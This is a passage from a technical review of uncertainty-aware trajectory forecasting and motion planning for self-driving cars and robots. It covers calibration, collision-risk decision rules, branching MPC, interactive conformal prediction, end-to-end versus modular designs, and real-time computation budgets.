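In the last two rows, the robot drove faster, predicted less risk and reached its goal less often when both uncertainties were too wide than when only the forecasts were too wide. Serfling and colleagues attribute this difference to probability dilution from widening both at once.

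The full table doesn't fit that explanation well. Widening the forecasts raised the success rate from 87.7% to 95.4% with the narrower localization uncertainty, and from 47.3% to 67.3% with the wider one. Widening the localization uncertainty lowered the success rate from 87.7% to 47.3% with the narrower forecasts, and from 95.4% to 67.3% with the wider ones. The drop therefore came from the localization setting, whether or not the forecasts were also too wide.

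The predicted risks don't follow the dilution curve either. A collision depends on the distance between robot and pedestrian, and the variance of that distance is the sum of the variances of their two positions. Starting from the first row, widening the localization uncertainty halved the predicted risk, which would place the robot beyond the peak of the curve. Widening the forecasts as well should then have lowered the risk further, but it rose from 0.04% to 0.76%. The robot drove differently in each setting, so the averages cover different encounters and the argument is not conclusive, but dilution alone doesn't explain the pattern.

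Poorer localization is a plausible alternative explanation. The team widened the uncertainty by raising the noise settings of the program that estimates the robot's position, which can change the estimate as well as its stated spread. A run counted as successful if the robot reached the goal area, and a robot with a poor position estimate can fail to get there without hitting anyone. The default noise setting lies between the two extremes, and its success rate in the same scene, 78%, was also between theirs. A cleaner experiment would leave the position estimate unchanged and widen only the uncertainty passed to the planner.

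The predicted risk was too low in all four settings, by a factor of about 2.6 in the third row and more than 100 in the second. Part of the reason may be that the risk formula covers too small an area. The team counted a collision whenever the robot's centre came within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian's, but the formula, as printed, uses a square with sides of 0.8 metres, which covers less than a third of the area within that distance. The paper also gives two different risk limits, with one equation rejecting plans whose collision probability is above 5% and another rejecting only those above 95%.

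When both uncertainties were too narrow, only the log-likelihood showed how confidently the planner had ruled out collisions that then happened. The Brier score was 0.047, almost the same as a forecaster would get by always stating the observed collision rate of 4.8%. The negative log-likelihood was 1.04, more than five times that forecaster's 0.19.

### The limit for rare events

Collisions in Serfling's crowded corridor were common enough to count. On the road, a planner may work with limits of 0.1% or far less, and checking such numbers takes an enormous amount of data. If the true collision probability is p, then n independent trials all pass without a collision with probability

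(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−n × p)

Concluding with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision is no higher than p takes about 3/p independent trials with no collisions. If the probability were p, the chance of seeing no collisions in n trials would be about e^(−np) for small p, which is at most 0.05 when n × p is at least 3.0.

| Claimed collision probability | Trials needed with no collision | Trials needed with one collision |
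|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The trials have to be independent, but successive forecasts are not. A car that forecasts ten times a second produces 36,000 forecasts in an hour, but sixty of them may concern the same six-second encounter with the same driver. Public datasets are also too small. The Argoverse 2 validation set has about 25,000 scenes, so even a perfect result could not support a probability below 0.012% per scene, and that figure would apply only to the difficult kind of scene that the dataset overrepresents.

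Conformal prediction has the same limit. A region with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 calibration cases, because with fewer it would have to be infinite. With exactly 999, its size is the largest error among them.

Checking the coverage of 95% ellipses reveals little about rarer, larger errors. Suppose a forecaster states the right spread in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% the true standard deviation is five times the stated one. Its 95% ellipses still cover 94.2% of positions, and detecting the shortfall from 95% would take thousands of independent cases. But errors of more than five stated standard deviations occur in 0.6% of cases instead of the forecast 0.0004%, about 1,600 times as often. A planner's reported collision probability of one in a million depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution far from its centre, where there are hardly any observations to check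 it against.

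## Choosing a path with uncertain forecasts

The planner must choose one path for the car even when the forecast contains many possible futures, so it needs a rule for weighing a small chance of a crash against a longer journey. Engineers mainly use three such rules, which can lead to different paths from the same forecast.

### Three decision rules

Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a junction and can cross ahead of an approaching car, cross behind it, or wait until the road is empty. Each second of delay adds a penalty of 1. Crossing ahead risks a scrape, which has a penalty of 200, and crossing behind risks a heavy side impact from the next car, which has a penalty of 1,000.

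| | Cross ahead | Cross behind | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 s | 3 s | 6 s |
| Collision probability | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Cost of a collision | 200 | 1,000 | – |
| Expected cost | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of futures | 200 | 103 | 6 |

*Expected cost* is the average over all futures:

expected cost = sum over futures of P(future) × cost of the plan in that future

By this rule the car crosses ahead, because 0.01 × 200 is only 2. A *chance constraint* first removes every plan that is too dangerous and then takes the cheapest of the rest:

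minimise the cost, subject to P(collision) ≤ limit

With a limit of 0.5%, crossing ahead drops out and the car crosses behind. The third rule, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes:

CVaR = (1 / a) × sum, over the worst fraction a of futures, of P(future) × cost

With a = 1%, the worst futures for crossing ahead are all collisions, so their average cost is 200. For crossing behind, a tenth of the worst futures are collisions, so the average cost is 3 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 103. Waiting costs 6 in every future, so it is the best plan under this rule. But the choice depends on a. All three plans have an average cost of 6 over the worst third of futures, and crossing ahead has the lowest average cost for larger fractions.

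Expected cost depends on the penalty assigned to a collision. If the penalty for the scrape were more than 400 units, crossing behind would have the lower expected cost. The 2026 planner from Tolksdorf and colleagues also chooses by expected cost. It sums expected severity over the horizon and all agents, weights later moments differently, and balances the total against progress. As printed, the formula also divides by the number of agents, so adding nine harmless cars to a scene with one dangerous car makes the danger count only a tenth as much against progress.

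A chance constraint ignores severity, and under a 0.5% limit, collision probabilities of 0.49% and 0.01% are equally acceptable. CVaR accounts for both severity and rarity, but it depends on the predicted futures supported by the least evidence. With 64 sampled futures, the worst 1% is less than one future, so the result is just the loss in the worst sample.

### Limits per step, per plan and per trip

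A limit can apply to each time step or to the whole plan. Suppose one plan has a collision probability of 0.9% at a single moment and none at any other. A second plan has 0.5% at each of ten moments, in different futures each time. A limit of 0.6% per step rejects the first plan and accepts the second, although the second has a total collision probability of 5%. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore put the constraint on the whole path:

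P(safe at every moment of the plan) ≥ 1 − α

Even with a low limit on the collision probability of each encounter, the risk over a whole trip can be high. If a trip includes 200 independent encounters and each has a collision probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one collision is 18%. Keeping the trip's total to 1 in 100,000 would require a limit of about 1 in 20 million per encounter, and no forecaster's test data can support a limit that low.

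A planner's risk limit is a poor estimate of its crash rate because most encounters stay far below the limit. The risk calculation also usually assumes that the car will follow its plan to the end, whereas a real car replans several times a second and can brake when it detects a hazard.

### Searching for a plan

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the start of the plan, and then plans again. The stochastic version takes the forecast's uncertainty into account, with the collision probability either as a constraint or as part of the cost. A typical cycle has five steps:

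1. Take the previous plan, drop the part the car has already driven, and use the rest as a first guess.
2. Calculate where the planned steering and acceleration would take the car at each future moment.
3. Calculate the cost of that path and its collision probability under the latest forecast.
4. Adjust the steering and acceleration to reduce the cost without exceeding the limit, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the improvement stops.
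5. Carry out the first steering and acceleration commands, then start again with a new forecast.

A planner that finds a permissible plan in one cycle may not find one in the next. Engineers call the guarantee that it will recursive feasibility, and Tolksdorf and colleagues note that stochastic MPC generally lacks it. If the forecast for a cyclist suddenly widens, every path may exceed the limit, so the car needs a fallback such as braking to a stop.

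The adjustments in step 4 are small, so the search tends to end with the same kind of plan it started with. If the first guess passes a parked van on the left, the search is unlikely to reach a better path on the right, because the paths in between run through the van.

Sampling planners start with many candidates instead. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a "Proposer-Ranker" design of this type for the company's self-driving system. Its first stage proposes a broad set of behaviours. A simple sampling planner might combine 5 routes through the junction with 12 speed profiles to get 60 candidates. It discards those the car can't physically follow, tests the rest against the forecast futures, and applies one of the decision rules.

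When a planner compares many paths using uncertain risk estimates and chooses the one with the lowest estimate, that path looks safer than it is. Suppose 60 candidate paths each have a true collision probability of 1%, and the planner tests each on its own 64 sampled futures. Each path has a 53% chance of showing no collisions, so the planner will almost certainly find a path with none and record its risk as zero. Testing the chosen path again on newly sampled futures gives an unbiased estimate of its risk.

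### One first action, several later responses

In their basic form, both kinds of planner look for one path that suits every future. But the ego vehicle will often learn what another driver is doing before it has to commit itself. *Planning with branches* takes advantage of this. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) gives the example of a car that doesn't know whether a nearby vehicle will yield. Its plan begins with one shared stretch and then splits into a branch for each possibility:

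cost = cost of the shared stretch + sum over modes of P(mode) × cost of that mode's branch

The shared stretch of the plan must be safe in every predicted mode, but each branch after it only has to be safe in its own mode. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) requires the same steering and acceleration in all modes until the branching time, so the car can wait until then to choose a branch.

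Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and has 40 metres to stop if a car pulls out of a side road. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a braking rate of v² / (2d), so it needs 15² / 80 = 2.8 m/s² if it brakes now. If it holds its speed for one second first, it has 25 metres left and needs 4.5 m/s². After 1.5 seconds, it has 17.5 metres left and needs 6.4 m/s².

If the other car has only a 20% chance of pulling out, braking later may still be better, because the ego vehicle usually won't have to brake. Discomfort in the table is the square of the peak deceleration, averaged over both outcomes.

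| Plan | Hardest braking if the car pulls out | Hardest braking if it stays | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 2.8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | 7.9 |
| Decide after 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 4.1 |
| Decide after 1.5 s | 6.4 m/s² | 0 | 8.3 |
| Slow at 0.7 m/s² for 1 s, then decide | 4.0 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² | 3.6 |

Waiting one second roughly halves the average discomfort, and slowing slightly during that second reduces it further. A planner without branches can't find the plan that slows slightly first, because it has to choose at the start whether to stop or go.

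The benefit disappears if the other driver's intention takes 1.5 seconds to become clear. After about 1.7 seconds, even an emergency stop at 8 m/s² would come too late. The branching time therefore has to match how soon the car can distinguish the outcomes, because a plan that branches too early relies on information the car won't have yet.

*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the branching time later than the next replanning cycle, so the car drives only the shared stretch before it gets a new plan. The printed objective function sums over the branches without weighting them by probability, so comfort in a 1% mode counts as much as comfort in a 99% mode. The search also starts from a weighted average of the ego vehicle's paths in the different modes. If those paths are "go" and "wait", the average can end in the middle of the junction, and the optimiser has to move away from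 it.

The number of branches grows quickly. If two other cars each have three possible reactions at every step, there are nine combinations after one step, 81 after two and about 3.5 billion after ten. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) limits this growth by branching only in the first few steps, after which each branch continues without splitting.

### The freezing robot problem

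In dense traffic, there may be no shared stretch that is safe in every mode. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) calls the result the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) distinguishes two causes of a robot freezing in a crowd. First, the forecasts can be so wide that together they block all the free space, which better forecasts can correct. Second, the planner may not account for people making room, in which case the robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would otherwise go.

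Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge into a line of cars with gaps of 20 metres. It is 4.5 metres long, and its planner requires 9 metres of clear road at each end, so it needs 22.5 metres. If the forecast assumes every driver will hold a steady speed, no gap is ever long enough. But if the driver behind one gap slows at 1 m/s² for three seconds, that gap grows by 4.5 metres to 24.5 metres, and the ego vehicle fits.

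Human drivers often get others to open such a gap by signalling and edging towards the lane. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this kind of cooperation, and they developed a joint forecasting model to do this. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, warns that modelling the robot and the people independently can make the robot too aggressive as well as too cautious. For example, a robot that expects a pedestrian to walk straight on may steer around them just as they step aside in the same direction.

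### Forecasts that respond to the plan

A conditional forecast includes the ego vehicle's candidate plan among its inputs:

P(other agents' paths | ego plan, past, map)

The planner uses a separate forecast for each candidate to calculate that candidate's cost. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes non-reactive and reactive versions of planning with branches. The non-reactive version assumes that the other driver will continue much as before, while the reactive version models how the driver responds. In the merging example, the non-reactive forecast gives no chance of a long enough gap, but a reactive one might give a probability of 0.7 if the ego vehicle signals and edges over.

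The car may push in dangerously because its forecast is that others will yield. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to waiting and 1,000 to a collision, and pushing in has no penalty if the other driver yields but causes a collision otherwise. If the forecast probability of yielding is 0.999, pushing in has an expected penalty of 1, so the planner chooses it. If the true probability is 0.98, the expected penalty is 20, four times that of waiting. The planner also compares many candidate paths, so it tends to pick those for which the forecast is too optimistic.

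Learning from recordings makes this error likely, because human drivers usually push in only when they expect the other driver to let them. Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters, 50 of the other drivers slowed slightly before anyone pushed in. People pushed in only in front of those 50, and 49 of them yielded. A network that can't detect the slight slowing will learn that pushing in makes others yield 98% of the time. If the ego vehicle then pushes in during all 100 encounters, and 25 of the 50 drivers who hadn't slowed manage to brake in time, only 74 drivers yield in total. A network that detects the slowing avoids this mistake, but it has no examples of how the other 50 drivers respond when someone pushes in.

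Planning with branches reduces the danger. The ego vehicle can signal and edge towards the lane while keeping a branch in which it drops back, and merge only after it detects that the other car has made room. The part of the plan that the branches share should also be safe if the other driver ignores the signal.

### When a new plan changes other people's behaviour

People's reactions to the car also undermine calibration. Suppose engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their forecast paths while a car drives cautiously, and use conformal prediction to draw regions that contain 90% of the paths. The regions are small, so the planner has the car drive faster and closer to pedestrians. Pedestrians now behave differently, and the regions may no longer contain 90% of their paths. New recordings would give new regions, which would change the plan again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call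 this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Their paper and *Who Moved My Distribution?*, by Binny and Dixit, both appeared in November 2025 and offer different guarantees.

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the regions stop changing. In each round, the ego vehicle drives with the current regions, and the program records how the others respond and moves the region sizes most of the way towards the new values. The process converges if each change in the regions leads to a smaller change in the next round. For example, if each change is half the previous one, a change of 1 metre leads to changes of 0.5 metres and then 0.25 metres. The safety guarantee applies only once the regions have stopped changing.

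The method was tested on simulated vehicles crossing a circle. The regions were allowed to miss up to 15% of positions with two agents and 10% with three. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Calibration | Collisions, 2 agents | Positions missed, 2 agents | Success, 2 agents | Collisions, 3 agents | Positions missed, 3 agents | Success, 3 agents |
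|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the forecaster retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too large with two agents, which caused deadlocks, and far too small with three. Repeating the calibration brought the share of missed positions close to the target or below it. But with two agents, calibrating once led to the fewest collisions, and with three, repeating it improved the success rate only when combined with retraining the forecaster. In a longer three-agent run without retraining, the regions began to change again, so the calibration had not reached a stable point.

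Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide a guarantee for every update, including the early ones. They start with a large region that they assume is safe, and then add a margin for the effect of each change of plan:

new radius = radius that covered the latest recordings + largest shift in others' paths that the new plan could cause

If κ is the largest such shift for each metre of change in the radius, and the latest recordings call for a smaller radius than the old one, this becomes

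new radius = (radius from recordings + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the radius calculated from the recordings is 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.5. The new radius is (0.8 + 1.0) / 1.5 = 1.2 metres. This is 0.8 metres smaller than the old radius, so the other vehicles' paths could shift by up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres. The new radius covers this shift in addition to the 0.8 metres from the recordings. Ordinary recalibration would set the radius to 0.8 metres and leave no room for the other vehicles' reaction.

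The method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the next plan will keep its collision probability below the limit. The team used 95% confidence for each update, so some updates in a long series may be invalid.

A bigger difficulty for road traffic is the requirement that a small change in the ego vehicle's plan cause only a small change in what others do. At the intersection, if the ego vehicle arrived half a second later, car A could go instead of waiting, which would move its path by tens of metres. A margin large enough to cover that change would probably leave the ego vehicle unable to cross.

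One simulation paired a car with a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster designed to ignore this reaction. The predicted region was meant to contain 90% of the pedestrian's paths, and each update used 1,000 runs. With ordinary recalibration, the region contained almost none of the paths in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage also fell almost to zero. The new method kept coverage at the target, and its radius settled at about 0.78 metres. Low coverage is less of a safety concern here than it would usually be, because this pedestrian left the region by moving away from the car.

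In a second simulation, with six small drones, every method avoided all collisions, even the methods without the extra margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so changes in the ego drone's plan made little difference. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1. The team set κ at 0.6, but their proof of convergence requires a value below one third, so the proof doesn't explain why the radius settled.

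*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the per-update approach to teams of cooperating robots. In a simulation of ground and aerial robots moving in formation, leaving out the margin for changed behaviour reduced coverage to below the 90% target and increased the share of robots that hit obstacles. Engineers can estimate how strongly these robots will react because they design all of them, but a carmaker has no such control over other drivers.

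All this evidence comes from simulations in which the same type of encounter can run hundreds of times. On public roads, the closest equivalent is a software release that changes how an entire fleet drives. These results suggest that engineers should recheck the forecaster's calibration after each such release, even if the forecaster hasn't changed.

### Separate modules or a single network

When forecasting and planning are separate modules, the forecaster passes probabilities to the planner, and engineers can record them, check them and set a limit on them. But the forecaster usually trains on distance errors alone, so a 1-metre error for a car behind a wall counts as much as one for a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path. If the two modules train together, training also adjusts the forecaster to reduce errors in the planned path, so it can learn which forecasting errors matter.

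A second problem with separate modules is that someone has to set the trade-offs in the decision rules, such as treating a scrape as equal to 200 seconds of delay. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company had favoured modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced them with an *end-to-end* network, which turns sensor data into driving commands and learns such trade-offs from recorded driving. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces a post in which Elluswamy also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". The British company Wayve also trains one network for the whole driving task, and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities.

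Waymo trains its model end to end too, but said in 2025 that the model also represents objects and road layout explicitly, partly so that other software can check its plans while the car is driving. A separate validation layer checks every path the network proposes. In 2026 Waymo said that this layer applies physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision. The company considers pure end-to-end systems too hard to understand when they fail.

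Two developers of self-driving trucks also combine learning with fixed rules. Torc, which introduced its current design in 2025, keeps modules for perception, prediction and planning but trains them end to end and adds rule-based guardrails. Aurora requires its learned driver to obey clear traffic rules, which it calls invariants, and expects that systems described as end-to-end won't be purely end-to-end in practice. A jointly trained system can therefore still produce a forecast that people can inspect, depending on which intermediate results its developers keep and whether anything else in the vehicle uses them.

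In a system with separate modules, the collision probability can help choose the path. In a design like Waymo's, the network can generate a path from internal signals that the explicit forecasts don't fully capture, so a collision probability computed from those forecasts is mainly useful for checking the path afterwards. A pure end-to-end network doesn't have to produce a collision probability. Engineers can still run a separate forecaster and calculate one for the chosen path, but a low value wouldn't show why the network chose that path.

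Such a check is most valuable if it fails in different cases from the driving network. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path in 1% of difficult encounters and the check misses 10% of dangerous paths. If the misses are unrelated to the network's mistakes, a dangerous path gets through in 0.1% of encounters. If both rely on the same wrong forecast, the rate could be as high as 1%. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 account the driving model also produces signals for validation, so it is unclear how much the two share.

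Developers are also working on ways to examine the networks themselves. Motional and MIT researchers have proposed CW-Net, a method for making a driving network's reasoning easier to interpret. Its explanations may help engineers find mistakes, but they don't replace a predicted collision probability that engineers can compare with how often collisions happen. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives a limit on collision probability or reports such a comparison.

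## Fitting the computation into the driving cycle

At ten driving cycles a second, a new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds, and a car at 20 m/s covers 2 metres between scans. Perception, tracking, forecasting, risk checks, planning and control must together fit within those 100 milliseconds for each cycle to finish before the next starts. Some of the methods described so far take only a small part of that time, but others could take all of it in heavy traffic.

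### The time budget

An engineering team might allot 40 ms to perception and tracking, 30 ms to forecasting, 25 ms to risk checks and planning, and 5 ms to control. Published limits for forecasting alone vary widely. *MAVEN-T* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 ms as a common requirement for highly automated cars, while *TURBO* (2025) allows 250 ms, based on reported running times of open-source driving software. *Work-in-Progress* (Yano and Azumi, 2025) proposes dividing the time limit for the whole chain in Autoware, an open-source driving system, into a deadline for each part.

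A system whose forecaster takes 250 ms can still produce ten plans a second if it processes several scans at once, but each plan then uses older information. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) describes this trade-off on a drone. One copy of its network took 180 ms per image and produced 5.5 results a second. Running several copies on staggered images raised the rate but also made the average result older, partly because the copies competed for the same processor.

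Two simulation studies added delays to networks that drive directly from camera images. In *SWIFT* (2026), the driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with one second. At one second, the car succeeded on fewer than 1% of its routes. Performance fell much more abruptly in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where the car finished at least about 92% of routes with added delays of up to 100 ms, but at most 8% with 200 ms. Neither study gives a general limit, because the networks and tests differed and *SWIFT* also lowered the number of decisions per second as the delay grew. Both suggest that a delay of about 100 ms for the whole chain is workable.

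### Average and worst-case delay

The average running time is a poor guide to how often a forecast is late. If 1% of cycles overrun, a car with ten cycles a second has a late plan every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. Engineers therefore also report a high percentile, such as the delay that 99% of cycles stay within. The other 1% take longer, and engineers can bound the worst case only by limiting the amount of work in a cycle.

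Whether a model meets its deadline also depends on when timing starts and stops. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested large driving models against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The highest-scoring model, DriveVA, met the deadline in a parked car when the timing covered only the network. On the test track, the median delay from the newest camera image to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds, and all 622 plans were late.

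Preparing the data can take longer than running the network. Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, installed a forecaster on an embedded computer for monitoring an intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The network took 28 ms for about 40 road users. Forecasting took 143 ms with data preparation included, even though that test had only 20 to 30 objects per frame. Detection, tracking and risk assessment brought the total to 194 ms, so only 2.21 seconds of the 2.4-second forecast remained when the result was ready.

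### Where the cost grows

Ten agents with six possible paths each can combine in about 60 million ways. Konstantinidis and colleagues avoid scoring them all by using a *beam search*, which adds one agent at a time and keeps the best six partial combinations at each step. This reduces the number of combinations scored to 6 + 9 × 36 = 330.

The search still finds the six combinations with the highest products. If a partial combination ranks seventh, each of the six above it can take the same remaining paths and still rank higher. However, the steps have to run one after another, while a graphics processor is fast mainly because it does thousands of calculations at once.

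Attention compares every token with every other. A scene with 50 agents and 200 lane segments has 250 tokens and 62,500 pairs in each round of attention, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. The running time may hardly rise at first, because the processor handles many pairs in parallel. Duan and colleagues timed the forecaster C2F-TP on an embedded computer at 49 ms for 5 agents, 51 ms for 10, and 84 ms for 30.

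Risk checks can take more computation than the forecast. A planner that tests 400 candidate plans at 40 time steps against 20,000 samples makes 320 million evaluations per cycle, or 3.2 billion a second at ten cycles a second. If each evaluation has to check ten agents separately, the total is ten times higher.

### Running times on a workstation

Konstantinidis and colleagues timed their joint forecasters on one workstation graphics card, a Quadro RTX 6000. They also fitted a formula to the times:

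time = fixed part + cost per agent × number of agents + cost per lane element × number of lane elements

The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a scene with 100 lane elements.

| Method | Average time, with standard deviation | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, recombined | 31.6 ± 8.6 ms | 22 ms | 49 ms |
| Scene-level training only | 16.3 ± 2.0 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms |
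| Separate output networks, with attention between scenes | 19.5 ± 2.8 ms | 19 ms | 20 ms |
| CVAE | 22.7 ± 7.2 ms | 22 ms | 29 ms |

Recombination adds about 0.7 ms per agent, so it is slowest in crowded scenes, where the car has the most to check. If its times followed a bell curve, about 1% of forecasts would take longer than 52 ms, compared with 21 ms for scene-level training. The CVAE is slower than scene-level training because its decoder processes the whole scene once for each of the six futures. The version with attention between scenes takes only 3 ms longer than scene-level training alone and was clearly more accurate, so it looks like the best of the four for crowded scenes when time is short.

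### Running times on embedded computers

A car's computer has less power and cooling than a workstation, often has slower memory, and runs the rest of the driving software at the same time. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) compares a desktop RTX 5090 with the embedded Jetson AGX Thor. It lists similar computing speeds for the two, but the desktop card has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s and the Thor only 273 GB/s. The estimated minimum time to run the rover's network is therefore 108 ms on the desktop card and 340 ms on the Thor. The measured median on the desktop card was 225 ms, so such estimates can be far too low.

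Duan and colleagues timed ten existing forecasters and two of their own on a server graphics card (A100) and an embedded Jetson AGX Orin. In *EdgeVTP*, Kim, Neff and colleagues (2026) used older Jetson computers for forecasting from roadside cameras. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives one figure for an Orin, obtained without optimisation for that hardware.

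| Forecaster | Server | Embedded computer | Included in the embedded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 32.4 ms | 89.2 ms (AGX Orin) | Network |
| HiVT | 15.4 ms | 49.6 ms (AGX Orin) | Network |
| MAVEN-T, large version | 11.8 ms | 36.4 ms (AGX Orin) | Network |
| MAVEN-T, small copy | 5.1 ms | 14.6 ms (AGX Orin) | Network |
| MoRE, language-based | – | 90 ms (AGX Orin) | Network |
| FlowChain, in the Chattanooga system | – | 143 ms (AGX Thor) | Network and data preparation |
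| EdgeVTP, three versions | 3.2–4.6 ms | 12–16 ms (Xavier NX) | Network, finding neighbours and building paths |

The forecasting models in Duan's comparison took two to just over three times as long on the Orin as on the server. Tripling the workstation times of Konstantinidis and colleagues gives Orin estimates of about 95 ms for recombination, 49 ms for scene-level training and 68 ms for the CVAE. These are rough, because the workstation card differs from the A100 and a beam search doesn't slow down in the same way as a network. Even so, recombination would probably leave too little time for anything else in a 100 ms cycle.

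Duan's figures are approximate as well. For 20 agents, C2F-TP takes 52.6 ms on the Orin in one table and 65.2 ms in another. The paper also states that the small copy is 3.7 times as fast as the large version, but the small copy takes 14.6 ms and the large version 36.4 ms, a ratio of 2.5.

Large networks that handle the whole driving task are much slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) measured two of them on an Orin mounted in a vehicle. Its method for speeding up path generation cut the average time from 1.71 to 0.87 seconds for one and from 5.1 to 3.7 seconds for the other. At 20 m/s, a car covers 17 metres in 0.87 seconds.

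### Sharing and reusing work

The largest reduction in computation comes from encoding the scene once for all agents. A network that encodes it separately from each agent's viewpoint does the work 50 times for 50 agents. One encoding is enough if every agent and lane piece has its own coordinate frame, but the network must then represent the relation between each pair. At 128 numbers per pair, the 62,500 pairs in the example need 8 million numbers, which is a burden on a computer with slow memory.

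The scene also changes little from one cycle to the next, so *SHARP* keeps its encoding of the scene and its previous forecasts, processes only a short window of new observations, and merges the result with what it stored for each agent. Old mistakes can carry over, such as when a tracker swaps two cars' identities. The short windows help *SHARP* recover, but until it does, its forecasts for both cars may be wrong.

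*SWIFT* reuses a stored description of the surroundings while a slow part of the system takes 942 ms to update it. A fast part takes 110 ms to choose an action from new images and the stored description. If the updates run back to back, the stored description is between 0.9 and 1.9 seconds old. That is recent enough for the layout of a junction but far too old for the motion of a car that has just braked.

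Risk checks can share work between candidate plans. Serfling and colleagues draw one set of sample points for each time step and use it for every plan. With the numbers above, the planner computes the forecast at 40 × 20,000 = 800,000 points instead of 320 million, although it still has to combine every point with every plan. Shared samples make comparisons between plans steadier, but they can make all the plans look safer than they are at the same time.

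Serfling's team also calculate the growth of the robot's own position uncertainty only once per cycle, along the previous plan. A candidate that turns sharply is therefore assessed with the uncertainty calculated for the previous plan, even if that plan went straight.

### Doing less work

Many agents can't affect the ego vehicle's plan, so a system doesn't have to forecast them. Bang and colleagues treat vehicles slower than 2 m/s as fixed obstacles but always forecast pedestrians and cyclists. In a car, this rule would fail at the intersection with A and B, because both may be stopped at the line and the planner needs a forecast of which one will start moving. A safer filter would exclude an agent only if it couldn't reach the ego vehicle's path within the forecast horizon even by accelerating hard.

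Kim and colleagues limit the number of neighbours instead. Their network connects each vehicle to at most the 16 nearest vehicles within 20 or 30 metres, so 100 vehicles have at most 1,600 connections rather than 9,900. This keeps the running time predictable in dense traffic. But on a motorway, a car 40 metres behind and closing at 20 m/s is only two seconds away, and the network would leave it out until it came within range.

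In *distillation*, a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. Duan's small copy has about a sixth of the parameters of the original. On recordings of US motorways, its average error was 1.50 metres, compared with 1.47 for the original. Its error five seconds ahead was about 2% higher than the original's for cars keeping their lane and 1% higher for cars changing lanes, so it did not lose more accuracy on lane changes, which are harder to predict. Manoeuvres rarer than lane changes would need a separate check.

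The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation a forecaster needs. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, reduced the forecaster MTR from 65.2 to 9.3 million parameters, which cut the work per forecast from 10.3 to 1.7 billion operations. Another forecaster, Autobot, has only 1.5 million parameters but needs 1.9 billion operations.

Less precise arithmetic saves time without changing the network's design. In *HERON* (2026), optimisation and a switch to 8-bit numbers cut the running time of a network for a mobile robot arm from 872 to 115 ms on an Orin. The switch to 8-bit numbers lowered the average from 146 to 115 ms but raised the standard deviation from 21 to 34 ms. The average plus two standard deviations hardly changed, going from 188 to 183 ms, so the slowest cycles may have gained very little. A forecasting network's final probabilities should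 stay in a finer format, because an 8-bit scale from 0 to 1 has steps of about 0.004 and would round a probability of 0.001 to zero.

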